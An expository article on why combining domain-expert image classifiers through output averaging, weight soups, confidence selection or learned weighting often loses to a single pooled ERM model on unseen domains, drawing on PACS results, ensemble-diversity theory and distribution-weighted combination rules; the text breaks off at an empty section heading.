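# Combining domain experts on an unfamiliar test domain: why averaging, weight soups and picking the most confident expert can lose to a single model

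## Domain experts, unseen domains and the baseline they must beat

Domain generalization is the study of how to make models work on kinds of data that their training set did not contain. For example, a tumour detector may be used at a hospital that contributed no slides to its training, or an animal classifier may receive pictures from a newly installed camera trap. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets around problems like these. One approach is to train a specialist model on each kind of data available and combine the specialists when unfamiliar data arrives. A simpler approach is to train one model on all the data together. In several tests, the usual ways of combining specialists have done worse than the single model.

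In *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018) define a *domain* as a probability distribution over pairs of an input and its label. For pictures, the distribution describes how often each picture appears and with which label. Researchers only have a sample from it, so in practice a domain is a folder of photographs or a folder of sketches. A *source domain* is one that at least one model trained on. A *distribution shift* occurs when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data.

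### Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

PACS is a small image benchmark with 9,991 pictures in four domains (photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch) and seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house, person). In *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) assembled it from existing photo and sketch collections and Google Images because they thought the older benchmarks were too easy. Those contained only photographs, which differed by camera or by how people collected them. To check that PACS was harder, they compared a network trained on the test domain with one trained on the other domains. Training on the other domains lowered accuracy by an average of 20.2 points on PACS and 10.0 points on VLCS, an older benchmark made of four photo collections.

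Koh and colleagues are less enthusiastic about such tests. Going from cartoons to photographs is a clean experiment, but few real deployments involve a shift like that, and a model that is robust to one kind of shift may not be robust to another.

Suppose sketches are the unfamiliar data, which leaves photos, art and cartoons as the source domains. A *domain expert* is a network that trained, or at least finished its training, on only one source domain, so there is a photo expert, an art expert and a cartoon expert. Nearly everyone starts from a network that can already classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then *fine-tunes* it, which means training it further on the new data. *Off-domain* describes how an expert behaves on data unlike its own source domain.

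The *pooled model* is a single network that trains on all three source domains together by empirical risk minimization (ERM). That only means choosing the parameters θ that make the average error on the training examples as small as possible. With K source domains and Nₖ examples in domain k, Li and colleagues minimize

(1/K) Σₖ (1/Nₖ) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ; θ) is the network's prediction for example i of domain k and yᵢ is the correct label. One θ serves every domain, and nothing in the formula tries to make the network robust to a new one.

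A single model trained on pooled data with ERM is a strong baseline. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) carefully reimplemented ERM and got 85.7% accuracy on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best published method they found. Part of the gain may come from a larger network, since they used ResNet-50 and most earlier work on PACS used ResNet-18. Still, any more complex method, including a combination of experts, has to beat a pooled model of the same size and with the same tuning.

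### Leaving one domain out

In *leave-one-domain-out* testing each domain takes a turn as the unfamiliar one. Kritikos, Spanos and Voulodimos (2026), in *CrossFlowDG*, write the final score as (1/N) Σᵢ R₋ᵢ, where N is the number of domains and R₋ᵢ is the accuracy on domain i of a model whose training left domain i out. With the image counts in *Fuse and Attend* (2022), the four runs on PACS look like this:

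| Domain left out | Test images | Pooled model's training images | Each expert's training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 1,670 | 8,321 | art 2,048; cartoon 2,344; sketch 3,929 |
| Art painting | 2,048 | 7,943 | photo 1,670; cartoon 2,344; sketch 3,929 |
| Cartoon | 2,344 | 7,647 | photo 1,670; art 2,048; sketch 3,929 |
| Sketch | 3,929 | 6,062 | photo 1,670; art 2,048; cartoon 2,344 |

The true training sets are a little smaller than the table shows, because researchers set part of each source domain aside for validation. The table also shows that each expert has less data to learn from than the pooled model. In the sketch run, the photo expert has 1,670 images and the pooled model has 6,062. For the experts to beat the pooled model, the benefit of specialization has to outweigh the loss of data.

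The left-out domain must also play no part in choosing the model. Training involves many decisions besides the weights, such as the learning rate, when to stop, and which of twenty runs to keep. If a researcher makes these decisions by looking at accuracy on the sketches, the sketches have indirectly become training data, and the score no longer measures performance on an unfamiliar domain. The same is true if the researcher uses even a few sketches to tune the weights for combining experts.

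Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three ways to choose a model. The first sets aside part of every source domain and keeps the model that does best on those parts pooled together. The second holds out each source domain in turn and keeps the settings with the best average score on the held-out domains. They call this leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, which is confusing because a test protocol has nearly the same name, whereas this selection method uses only the source domains. The third, an "oracle", chooses on the test domain itself. They allow it 20 evaluations there and report it for comparison, but do not consider it a valid benchmark.

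*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much accuracy improves with oracle selection, which uses test-domain data to choose the model. On three test domains of NICO++, a benchmark that varies the background behind objects, average accuracy rose from 74.28% to 75.54%, a gain about as large as the margin by which ERM beat its rivals on PACS. On three domains of the much larger DomainNet, the gain was only 0.07 points. Current work still prohibits using target data this way. For example, *PAPT++* (2026) uses a harder version of PACS, with one source domain and the other three as targets, and keeps target data out of both training and model selection.

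The protocol does not prevent pretraining from leaking information about the test domain. Yu and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and compared training only its last layer on the source domains with training the whole network. Training only the last layer gave 97.7% accuracy on held-out photographs and 45.9% on held-out sketches, while training the whole network gave 97.4% and 77.1%. Adapting the whole network to paintings, cartoons and sketches added nothing on photographs, which ImageNet had already covered. Newer pretrained models make this problem worse. Kritikos and colleagues note that recent methods often exceed 99% on the photo domain, and *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), a survey of methods that start from the image-and-text model CLIP, describes PACS as a whole as near-saturated. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023)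 argues that benchmarking domain generalization is a contradiction in terms, because a domain is no longer strictly unseen once researchers have evaluated on it.

That is right as a matter of definition. It probably distorts the absolute scores more than the comparison between experts and a pooled model, provided both start from the same pretrained network and are tested on the same heavily reused test set. But a tie on photographs is weak evidence, and the sketch and cartoon results deserve more attention.

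### Softmax, cross-entropy and entropy

The last layer of a classifier puts out one score per class. *Softmax* turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)),

where z(c) is the score of class c. Take a sketch of a horse and, to keep the arithmetic short, only three of the seven classes. Suppose the cartoon expert's scores are 1 for dog, 2 for horse and 0 for giraffe. The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090.

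*Cross-entropy* is the usual training loss. For one example, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, here −ln 0.665 = 0.41. The loss would be 0 if the probability assigned to horse were 1, and 4.6 if that probability were 0.01.

*Entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are. It equals −Σ p(c) ln p(c) over all classes. For the cartoon expert it is 0.83. With three classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when all three are equally probable.

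Cross-entropy needs the correct label and entropy does not. Entropy is therefore available at test time, when nobody has labels, and for the same reason it can be very low on a wrong answer. Add two more experts, again with invented numbers:

| Expert | Dog | Horse | Giraffe | Entropy | Cross-entropy (correct class: horse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
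| Art | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Photo | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.08 | 5.01 |

The photo expert has the lowest entropy of the three and by far the highest loss.

### The combination rules in one notation

*Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main options for combining language-model experts, and its notation also works for images. Let θₖ be the parameters of expert k, and p(y | x; θₖ) the probability it assigns to label y for input x. The weights λₖ are never negative and add up to 1.

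Fixed weights on the outputs give

p(y | x) = Σₖ λₖ p(y | x; θₖ).

With equal weights, λₖ = 1/K, this is *output averaging*. In the example, it gives 0.51 for dog and 0.39 for horse, so the combined prediction repeats the photo expert's error. Every input must pass through all K networks.

Fixed weights on the parameters give a single new network,

θ̄ = Σₖ λₖ θₖ, with predictions p(y | x; θ̄).

This is *parameter averaging*, also called "weight soup" or "merging". It needs one pass per input. You can't work out its answer from the table above, because the answer depends on the networks' weights rather than their outputs.

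Weights that depend on the input give

p(y | x) = Σₖ λₖ(x) p(y | x; θₖ).

A learned function that supplies λₖ(x) is a *weighting module*, also known as a gate or router. If it assigned the horse sketch weights of 0.6 for the cartoon expert, 0.3 for art and 0.1 for photo, horse would win with 0.55. The weights can also be set without a learned module. *Confidence selection* puts all the weight on the expert with the lowest entropy. In the example, that is the photo expert, so the answer is dog. The *distribution-weighted rule* of Hoffman and colleagues makes each expert's weight proportional to the input's probability under that expert's source domain, times a constant for the domain. Lotfi and colleagues apply input-dependent weights to the experts' parameters instead, θ̄(x) = Σₖ λₖ(x) θₖ, and call that routing, so a "router" in a paper may weight either predictions or parameters.

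This arithmetic doesn't show that one rule is better than another. If the photo expert had been undecided, output averaging and confidence selection would both have predicted horse.

### Three places the test data can come from

The easiest case is when the test data comes from one of the source domains, such as a new batch of photographs. One expert was trained on that domain, so the only difficulty is identifying that expert.

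A *mixture target* contains data from several source domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, in unknown proportions. Hoffman and colleagues write it as D = Σₖ λₖ Dₖ, where Dₖ is source domain k and λₖ is its share of the data, not a weight on an expert. Every image still comes from some expert's home domain. Koh and colleagues call a change in the proportions of familiar domains "subpopulation shift".

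A *new domain* is neither a source domain nor a mixture of source domains. If the experts are for photographs, paintings and cartoons, sketches are a new domain and every expert is off-domain. Real problems can be familiar in some ways and new in others. For example, one *WILDS* dataset has satellite images from familiar regions but new years.

A result for one of these cases need not hold for the others, and researchers are not always careful about this. Hoffman and colleagues prove that if every expert has an expected loss of at most ε on its own domain, and the domains agree on how inputs map to labels, then for any δ > 0 some distribution-weighted rule has a loss of at most ε + δ on every mixture of those domains. For a target outside the mixtures, their bound also depends on how far the target is from them, measured by the Rényi divergence between the distributions, and sketches may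 not be close to any mixture.

Li, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance*, derive a risk bound that can favour experts over a pooled model. The bound assumes that the target domain is a mixture of the training domains, but their experiments test on domains left out of training. The experimental results may still be valid, but the theorem does not explain them. Lotfi and colleagues find that input-dependent weights work best, but they too do not test on unseen domains, since they use the same 256 tasks that their experts' training covered.

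### Why experts might help anyway

The argument for using domain experts on a new domain is that it may resemble one of the domains they were trained on. *LFME* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of experts trained on infographics, real photographs and "quickdraw" pictures (fast doodles), then tested on sketches. Sketches look much more like doodles than photographs, so it seems sensible to rely mostly on the doodle expert, whose parameters did not also have to fit photographs or infographics. The idea is older than current networks. The PACS paper, by Li and colleagues, already lists the strategy of predicting which known domain a test image is closest to and using that domain's classifier.

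For domain experts to work on an unseen domain, that domain must resemble a source domain in ways that matter to a network, which may differ from the similarities people notice. The right expert must also be selected, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge on their conference poster that the test data's domain is unknown. PACS is a difficult test of this approach because it has no doodles, and Li and colleagues describe sketch as the domain most different from the other three. Cartoon is perhaps the closest to it. When Chen and colleagues ran the simple combination rules on PACS, all of them scored lower on average than the pooled model.

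## A direct test: four ways of combining experts on PACS

Chen and colleagues' 2024 comparison on PACS is useful because the experts train in the same way throughout and only the rule for combining them changes. Over the four left-out domains, the pooled model averaged 79.8% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for output averaging, 76.5% for parameter averaging, 76.0% for confidence selection and 73.5% for a learned weighting module.

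Chen and colleagues included these rules as baselines for their own method, which uses the experts only to help train a single model. They had little reason to tune the rules, and they used each in its simplest form.

### How the networks trained

Every network is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Each training batch contains images from all three source domains. The pooled model trains on the whole batch, while each expert trains only on the images from its own domain. Both use ordinary cross-entropy loss, so they differ only in the domains they train on.

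The experts train alongside the single model they help to train, and one optimizer updates all of the networks with the same learning rate. But the experts share no layers with one another and receive no gradients from the single model, so for this comparison they count as separately trained specialists.

Chen and colleagues ran all their tests in DomainBed, the benchmark suite of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. For each left-out domain they ran 60 trials, 20 for each of three random seeds, and varied settings such as the learning rate, batch size and dropout from trial to trial. They chose models by accuracy on held-out images from the source domains. They also reran the pooled model instead of copying a published score.

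### How the four rules worked

Output averaging and parameter averaging gave each expert a weight of one third. Confidence selection picked an expert for each test image, so the cartoon expert might classify one sketch and the photo expert the next.

The weighting module was a fourth ResNet-18, which Chen and colleagues trained as a domain classifier. It received the same training images as the experts, but its labels were "photo", "art" and "cartoon" instead of "dog" and "horse". Its output for an image x is a set of probabilities W(x)ᵢ, one for each source domain i, and the combined prediction is

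Σᵢ W(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Nothing in the module's training depends on which experts classify an image correctly. It learns where a picture came from, on the assumption that this also indicates whom to trust.

The formula doesn't make clear whether the module weights the experts' probabilities or their raw scores before softmax. Elsewhere in the paper, Eᵢ(x) stands for the raw scores, so read literally, the module weights those. The choice can matter a lot. In the earlier example of the horse sketch, averaging the three experts' probabilities gave 0.51 for dog. Averaging their scores and then applying softmax gives about 0.70, because the overconfident photo expert has the most extreme scores. Chen and colleagues also don't specify which they used for plain output averaging.

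### Most of the loss is on cartoons

The table shows accuracy on each left-out domain in percent, with the spread across trials.

| Domain left out | Pooled model | Output averaging | Parameter averaging | Confidence selection | Weighting module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 78.0 ± 1.3 | 78.4 ± 1.3 | 76.8 ± 2.3 | 74.8 ± 0.8 | 68.4 ± 1.8 |
| Cartoon | 73.4 ± 0.8 | 65.0 ± 1.6 | 63.0 ± 0.6 | 64.8 ± 1.8 | 65.1 ± 1.1 |
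| Photo | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 92.4 ± 0.3 | 93.4 ± 0.2 | 91.9 ± 0.5 | 92.3 ± 0.5 |
| Sketch | 73.6 ± 2.2 | 71.8 ± 0.5 | 72.6 ± 1.5 | 72.6 ± 2.6 | 68.1 ± 1.9 |
| Average | 79.8 ± 0.4 | 76.9 ± 0.1 | 76.5 ± 0.6 | 76.0 ± 0.8 | 73.5 ± 0.3 |

Output averaging is 0.4 points ahead of the pooled model on art, but that is only about eight of 2,048 paintings and well within the spread, so it is best treated as a tie. It trails the pooled model by 1.7 points on photographs, 1.8 on sketches and 8.4 on cartoons, so cartoons account for almost three quarters of its total deficit. Over the other three domains it trails by only 1.0 point, 80.9% to 81.9%.

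Parameter averaging shows much the same pattern, with cartoons accounting for 10.4 of the 13.3 points it loses. Confidence selection loses 8.6 points on cartoons and 3.2 on art. On sketches, none of these three rules is clearly worse than the pooled model, whose score varies by 2.2 points. This is a little surprising, since sketches are supposed to be the domain least like the others.

The weighting module fails on a different domain, art, where it drops to 68.4%, which is 9.6 points below the pooled model and 10.0 below output averaging. It also loses 5.5 points on sketches, though on cartoons it is marginally the best of the four rules. Output averaging uses experts trained in exactly the same way, so the experts can't explain the gap between the two rules on art. Unless the gap arises because one rule combines scores and the other probabilities, the module's weights made the predictions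 much worse than no weighting.

The choice of rule matters a great deal on art, where the four scores span 10 points, but hardly at all on cartoons, where they span 2.1 points, from 63% to 65.1%. Since such different rules score so similarly on cartoons, the experts themselves probably lack something that cartoons require.

### The experts are better at home, but not by much

One possible explanation is that the experts were simply bad classifiers. Chen and colleagues checked this by testing them on held-out images from their own source domains:

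| Model | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 94.8 | 96.2 | 98.5 | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| Experts, each on its own domain | 95.4 | 96.3 | 98.7 | 96.4 | 96.7 |

The experts win on all four. They also win on TerraInc, a set of animal pictures from camera traps in four locations, where they average 91.1% and the pooled model averages 90.3%. Chen and colleagues think this is because patterns from the other domains contaminate the pooled model. Whatever the reason, poorly trained experts do not explain the results on new domains.

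But this advantage averages only 0.3 points on PACS, and is 0.1 on cartoons and 0.2 on photographs. Even if the test data came from the source domains and a perfect module sent every image to the right expert, accuracy would be only about 0.3 points above the pooled model's 96.4%. That small gain has to make up for whatever the experts lose by never having trained on the other domains.

### How good was each expert on the new domain?

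Chen and colleagues do not report how accurate each expert is alone, and this is the most important omission in the comparison. Output averaging got 65.0% on cartoons, which would be 10 points better than the experts if each alone got 55%, but 10 points worse than the best expert if it got 75%.

An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Improved Test-Time Adaptation for Domain Generalization* (2023), has numbers that can stand in for the missing ones. It reports results for ERM models trained on one PACS domain and tested on the other three, again with ResNet-18 and 60 trials. Its pooled model has the same 79.8% average. The single-domain models are not the same networks as the 2024 experts, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful.

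| New domain | Trained on photo | Trained on art | Trained on cartoon | Trained on sketch | Output averaging | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 59.6 | – | 70.4 | 52.8 | 78.4 | 78.0 |
| Cartoon | 44.7 | 67.3 | – | 68.1 | 65.0 | 73.4 |
| Photo | – | 91.7 | 82.3 | 58.4 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| Sketch | 56.5 | 60.1 | 68.1 | – | 71.8 | 73.6 |

On every new domain, even the best single-domain model is worse than the pooled model. Knowing in advance which single-domain model was best for each new domain, and using it for every image there, would give an average of 74.6%, which is 5.2 points below the pooled model. Output averaging, parameter averaging and confidence selection all average more than 74.6%, so they do gain something from having several experts. The weighting module averages less, at 73.5%.

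Combining experts works best on Art, where output averaging beats the best single-domain model by 8 points. This gain requires the experts to make different mistakes on the same paintings. With the same kind of experts available, the weighting module scores 2 points less than the cartoon-trained model would alone.

Cartoons are the opposite case. The models trained on art and on sketches get 67.3% and 68.1%, but the photo-trained model gets only 44.7%, and an equal average gives it a third of the weight. If the stand-ins are accurate, the best expert is 5.3 points worse than the pooled model and output averaging is another 3.1 points worse, which together make up the 8.4-point deficit on cartoons. Weak experts therefore probably account for more of the deficit than bad combination does.

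A rule that chose the expert well for each image could still do better than 74.6%, because one expert may be right about an image that another gets wrong. Its accuracy could be at most the share of images that at least one expert classifies correctly, which Chen and colleagues do not report either.

### What the explanation rests on

Chen and colleagues think the three rules without a learned module fail because different models "may contribute differently in the test phase", which makes a simple average or a choice by confidence unrealistic. They think the weighting module fails because it has to generalize to the new domain, just as the experts do.

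Both ideas are plausible, but the paper only reports final accuracies. It doesn't show how well the module recognizes held-out images from the source domains, or which experts it favours when it receives a painting, and both would help test the idea about the module. If it sent most paintings to the photo expert, for instance, a score as low as 68.4% would make sense.

The explanation also fits confidence selection rather badly, since that rule already lets experts contribute differently by choosing one for each image. If the rule fails, either low entropy is a poor sign of which expert is right, or often no expert is right. The comparison doesn't separate these possibilities.

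Three experts have three times as many parameters as one pooled model, and the weighting module adds a fourth network. To test whether this difference in size matters, Chen and colleagues built a pooled model with four ResNet-18 branches feeding a single classifier, and trained it on all the source domains. It averaged 79.8%, the same as the smaller pooled model, so the experts lose by the same margin to a pooled model of their own total size.

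The baseline that beat them was not unusually strong. The pooled ResNet-50 that Chen and colleagues trained reached 83.1%, lower than the score Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported for the same kind of network.

### How far the result extends

Chen and colleagues compared the four rules only on PACS. They evaluated their own method on four other datasets, including TerraInc and DomainNet, but did not repeat the comparison there. Because so much of the deficit was on cartoons, the ranking could easily differ on a benchmark with other domains.

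The network is also small. *Improved Test-Time Adaptation* gives as a reason for using ResNet-18 that it can produce wider gaps between methods than larger models do, so the experts' deficit might shrink with a larger one. *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging* (2026) runs leave-one-domain-out tests on PACS and DomainNet with three sizes of vision transformer, a more recent type of image network. It compares merged experts with an ensemble of their raw scores and reports the experts' own performance on each domain.

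The amount of data is another factor, since each expert trained on only about a third of what the pooled model had. But it doesn't explain everything, because the sketch-trained model had the most images of any expert and was still the worst on both art and photographs. The art-trained model had about half as many images and got 91.7% on photographs, against 58.4% for the sketch-trained one. In that case, similarity between domains clearly mattered more than the number of images.

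Still, a control would help. One could divide the source images at random into three parts, train a model on each part and average the three. The problem would be specialization if that average matched the pooled model, or lack of data if it fell to 77%. Chen and colleagues did not run this test.

Finally, their experts never trained to work together. Chen and colleagues describe their output averaging as similar to *Domain Adaptive Ensemble Learning* (2020), known as DAEL, but there is a large difference in training. Write pᵢ for the output of expert i, p* for the target output and K for the number of experts. Training the experts individually minimizes

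(1/K) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − p*‖²,

the average of their separate errors. DAEL's collaborative training instead minimizes

‖(1/K) Σᵢ pᵢ − p*‖²,

the error of their average. Suppose that three experts give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Under individual training, the gradient for that class is (2/3)(0.9 − 1) ≈ −0.07 for each of the first two experts and −0.47 for the third. Under collaborative training it is (2/3)(0.7 − 1) = −0.20 for all three, because the average is 0.7. An expert that is already nearly right keeps changing for as long as the group is wrong. In DAEL's own ablation, collaborative training did better than individual training.

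The effect may be large. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues list results from DAEL's version of the benchmark, where DAEL averages 83.4% on PACS and the pooled model 79.5%. The gain comes from art (84.6% against 77.0%) and sketches (78.9% against 69.2%). On cartoons, DAEL is behind the pooled model, 74.4% to 75.9%. On OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles, DAEL averages 66.1% and the pooled model 64.7%. Averaging the outputs of experts can therefore beat a pooled model on new domains. But DAEL's experts are separate classifiers on top of one shared feature extractor, so much of the network learns from all the source domains, as a pooled model does. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from that sharing and how much from training the experts as a group.

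## Averaging the experts' predictions

DAEL trains its experts to be right as a group, but most people who average predictions train the models separately and take the mean afterwards. The mean is mathematically guaranteed to do no worse than the average model, whatever domain the test data come from. But when the models are domain experts, the average one can be a poor classifier on a new domain.

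### The average against the average expert

A loss function L is *convex* if the loss of a weighted average of predictions is never larger than the same weighted average of their losses:

L(Σₖ λₖfₖ, y) ≤ Σₖ λₖ L(fₖ, y).

Here fₖ is expert k's prediction, y is the correct answer, and the weights λₖ are non-negative and add up to 1. Squared error is convex. Cross-entropy is also convex, because minus the logarithm is a convex function of the probability of the correct class. The inequality holds for every input separately, so it holds in any domain.

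In the earlier horse sketch example, the three experts had cross-entropies of 0.41, 0.69 and 5.01, with a mean of 2.04. Averaging their probabilities gives "horse" a probability of 0.39, for a loss of 0.94. Averaging their raw scores before softmax gives a loss of 1.52, also below 2.04, because cross-entropy is convex in the raw scores too. Both methods still predict "dog".

For squared error we can say exactly how much the average gains. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, based their analysis on the disagreement among the members of an ensemble, which they called its *ambiguity*. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) contains a short derivation for any fixed weights. Let f = Σₖ λₖfₖ be the averaged prediction and write each expert's error as

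y − fₖ = (y − f) − (fₖ − f).

Square both sides and take the weighted average over the experts. The cross term is −2(y − f) Σₖ λₖ(fₖ − f), which is zero because the experts' deviations from their own average cancel. What remains, after rearranging, is

(y − f)² = Σₖ λₖ(y − fₖ)² − Σₖ λₖ(fₖ − f)².

The error of the averaged prediction equals the experts' average error minus their disagreement. Disagreement can't be negative, so the averaged prediction is never worse than the experts are on average, and it is better whenever they differ.

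The equation also explains what DAEL's collaborative training does. Its loss is the left side, the squared error of the averaged prediction, while training the experts individually minimizes only the first term on the right, their mean squared error. Collaborative training therefore also rewards experts for disagreeing. In the earlier case of three experts at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, subtracting the disagreement of 0.08 from the mean squared error of 0.17 gives the average's squared error of 0.09.

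*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the decomposition to other losses, including cross-entropy. If the ensemble averages raw scores, the gain in cross-entropy is

(1/K) Σₖ ln Σ꜀ exp(zₖ(c)) − ln Σ꜀ exp(z̄(c)),

where zₖ(c) is expert k's score for class c and z̄(c) is the mean score. The correct label doesn't appear in this formula or in the disagreement term for squared error. One can therefore measure the gain over the average expert on unlabelled data. People still use the identity this way round, to credit a model for what it adds to a group: *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies it to averaged probability forecasts.

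### What the guarantee leaves out

The equation contains no term for the best expert. The averaged prediction matches or beats that expert only if the disagreement is at least as large as the gap between the mean error and the best expert's error. That gap is wide when one expert is good and the rest are bad.

It also doesn't include the pooled model, which isn't a member of the group. On the PACS cartoons, output averaging scored 5.0 points above the mean accuracy of the stand-in experts and 8.4 points below the pooled model, which is consistent with the mathematics.

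Accuracy isn't covered either, because counting an answer as right or wrong is not a convex loss of the probabilities. *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) notes that in classification an ensemble's error can exceed the average error of its members. Suppose three experts give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01. Two of the experts are right, but the average probability is 0.34, so the ensemble is wrong.

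### One relevant expert among three

Now take the situation that domain experts are meant for. There are two classes, and one expert's source domain resembles the test image. That expert gives the correct class a probability of 0.7. The other two are off-domain, and the result depends on how they behave there:

| | Other two experts give 0.1 | Other two experts give 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged probability of the correct class | 0.30 (wrong) | 0.57 (right) |
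| Mean squared error of the experts | 0.570 | 0.197 |
| Disagreement | 0.080 | 0.009 |
| Squared error of the average | 0.490 | 0.188 |
| Squared error of the relevant expert | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The relevant expert is equally good in both columns. In the first, the two off-domain experts make confident errors that ruin the average. In the second, they spread their probability evenly, which adds the same amount to every class and so never changes which class comes first.

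Disagreement is about nine times larger in the column where the average is wrong. High disagreement on a new domain may only mean that some of the experts are badly wrong, so it is not a sign that averaging is working.

With three experts, the average stays right as long as the other two give the correct class a probability above 0.4. With nine others besides the relevant expert, they must give it almost 0.48 on average. Adding experts therefore leaves less room for off-domain errors, unless the relevant expert gets more weight. In the first column, that weight would have to be more than two thirds.

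Having more classes makes averaging safer if the experts' errors fall on different classes. Suppose the experts classify a picture of a horse into one of the seven PACS classes, and the two off-domain experts again give horse 0.1. If one puts 0.6 on dog and the other puts 0.6 on guitar, with the rest of every expert's probability spread evenly over the remaining classes, horse wins with 0.30, and dog and guitar get about 0.24 each. But if both put 0.6 on dog, dog wins with 0.42. Two experts that have both learned to rely on texture, for instance, might well make the same mistake on a sketch.

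### Two inputs that defeat every fixed weighting

Equal weights are an arbitrary choice, but *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) showed that for some problems no other weights do better.

Their example has only two possible inputs, a and b. The correct output is 1 for a and 0 for b. One source domain contains only a, and its expert always outputs 1. The other contains only b, and its expert always outputs 0. Each expert has zero error on its own domain. The test data are half a and half b.

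Give the first expert a weight of z and the second 1 − z. The combination outputs z for both inputs, so its expected absolute loss is

½(1 − z) + ½z = ½,

whatever z is. Tossing a coin would do as well. A model that trained on both domains could simply learn that a goes with 1 and b with 0.

The two experts produce the same pair of outputs, 1 and 0, for a and for b. Any rule that uses only those outputs, linear or not, must therefore treat the two inputs alike. Confidence selection is one such rule. To do better, a rule has to use the input itself.

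Hoffman and colleagues extended the example to losses used in training. For squared loss, a fixed weighting has an expected loss of ½(1 − z)² + ½z², which is smallest at z = ½, where it equals ¼. For cross-entropy, they used p domains, each with a single input and its own label, and experts that always give their own domain's label a probability of 1. With a weight of λₖ on expert k, the loss on domain k is −log λₖ. The weights add up to 1, so at least one is no larger than 1/p, and the loss on that domain is at least log(p). Equal weights reduce the worst-case loss to exactly log(p), the same as ignoring the input and giving every label the same probability.

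These existence results rule out any general theorem that if every expert does well on its own domain, some fixed average does well on all mixtures of the domains. They don't show that averaging is this bad in practice, since real experts rarely give the same answer to every input. How close they come to doing so on unfamiliar data has to be measured.

### Weighting by the density of the input

The remedy of Mansour and colleagues is the distribution-weighted rule. With Dₖ(x) for the probability of input x under source domain k, and constants zₖ that are non-negative and add up to 1, the rule is

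F(x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) fₖ(x), where wₖ(x) = zₖDₖ(x) / Σⱼ zⱼDⱼ(x).

In the two-point example, input a has probability zero under the second domain, so all the weight goes to the first expert, which is correct on a. For b, all the weight goes to the second expert, and the loss falls from ½ to 0. Real domains overlap more, but less extreme weights can still help. If an image is eight times as probable under the relevant domain as under each of the other two, equal constants give weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The experts' predictions of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 then average 0.58, compared with 0.30 under equal weights.

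The proof for a known mixture takes only a few lines. Let the target be D(x) = Σₖ λₖDₖ(x), with known proportions λₖ, and set zₖ = λₖ. The weights become λₖDₖ(x)/D(x). Write y(x) for the correct output and let εₖ ≤ ε be expert k's expected loss on its own domain. Then the loss of F on the target is

Σₓ D(x) L(F(x), y(x))

≤ Σₓ D(x) Σₖ [λₖDₖ(x)/D(x)] L(fₖ(x), y(x))

= Σₖ λₖ Σₓ Dₖ(x) L(fₖ(x), y(x))

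= Σₖ λₖεₖ ≤ ε.

The second line applies the convexity inequality from before. D(x) then cancels, so an expert's errors count only in proportion to how often its own domain produces the input. An expert can therefore be arbitrarily bad on inputs that its domain never produces without adding to the sum. With fixed weights, D(x) does not cancel, and every expert's errors outside its domain stay in the sum.

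Usually nobody knows the proportions. Setting all the zₖ equal keeps the loss to at most Kε for K experts, and Mansour and colleagues show that it can be of that order. With ten experts that each have a loss of 0.02, the bound is 0.2. Their main theorem, the original form of the guarantee described earlier, is much stronger. One choice of constants, with a tiny adjustment to the weights, keeps the loss to at most ε + δ on every mixture, where δ can be as small as one likes.

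The proof works by choosing the constants so that the combined predictor has nearly the same loss, γ, on every source domain. A fixed-point theorem ensures that such constants exist. The predictor's loss is then about γ on any mixture of the domains. On the mixture with proportions zₖ, the argument for known mixtures shows that the loss is at most about ε, so γ is at most about ε too. Fixed weights can also equalize the losses, but then γ can be large, as in the two-point example.

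But the right constants depend on the true labels. If one rule has to work for every labelling consistent with the experts' performance on their own domains, the bound rises to 3ε + δ. The theorem also gives no method for finding the constants. Ten years later, Hoffman and colleagues published an iterative algorithm that finds them by minimizing the largest gap between the predictor's loss on any one source domain and its loss on the mixture with proportions zₖ. The theorem implies that the smallest possible gap is essentially zero, so they could check whether the algorithm had found the best solution.

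### Digits and office objects

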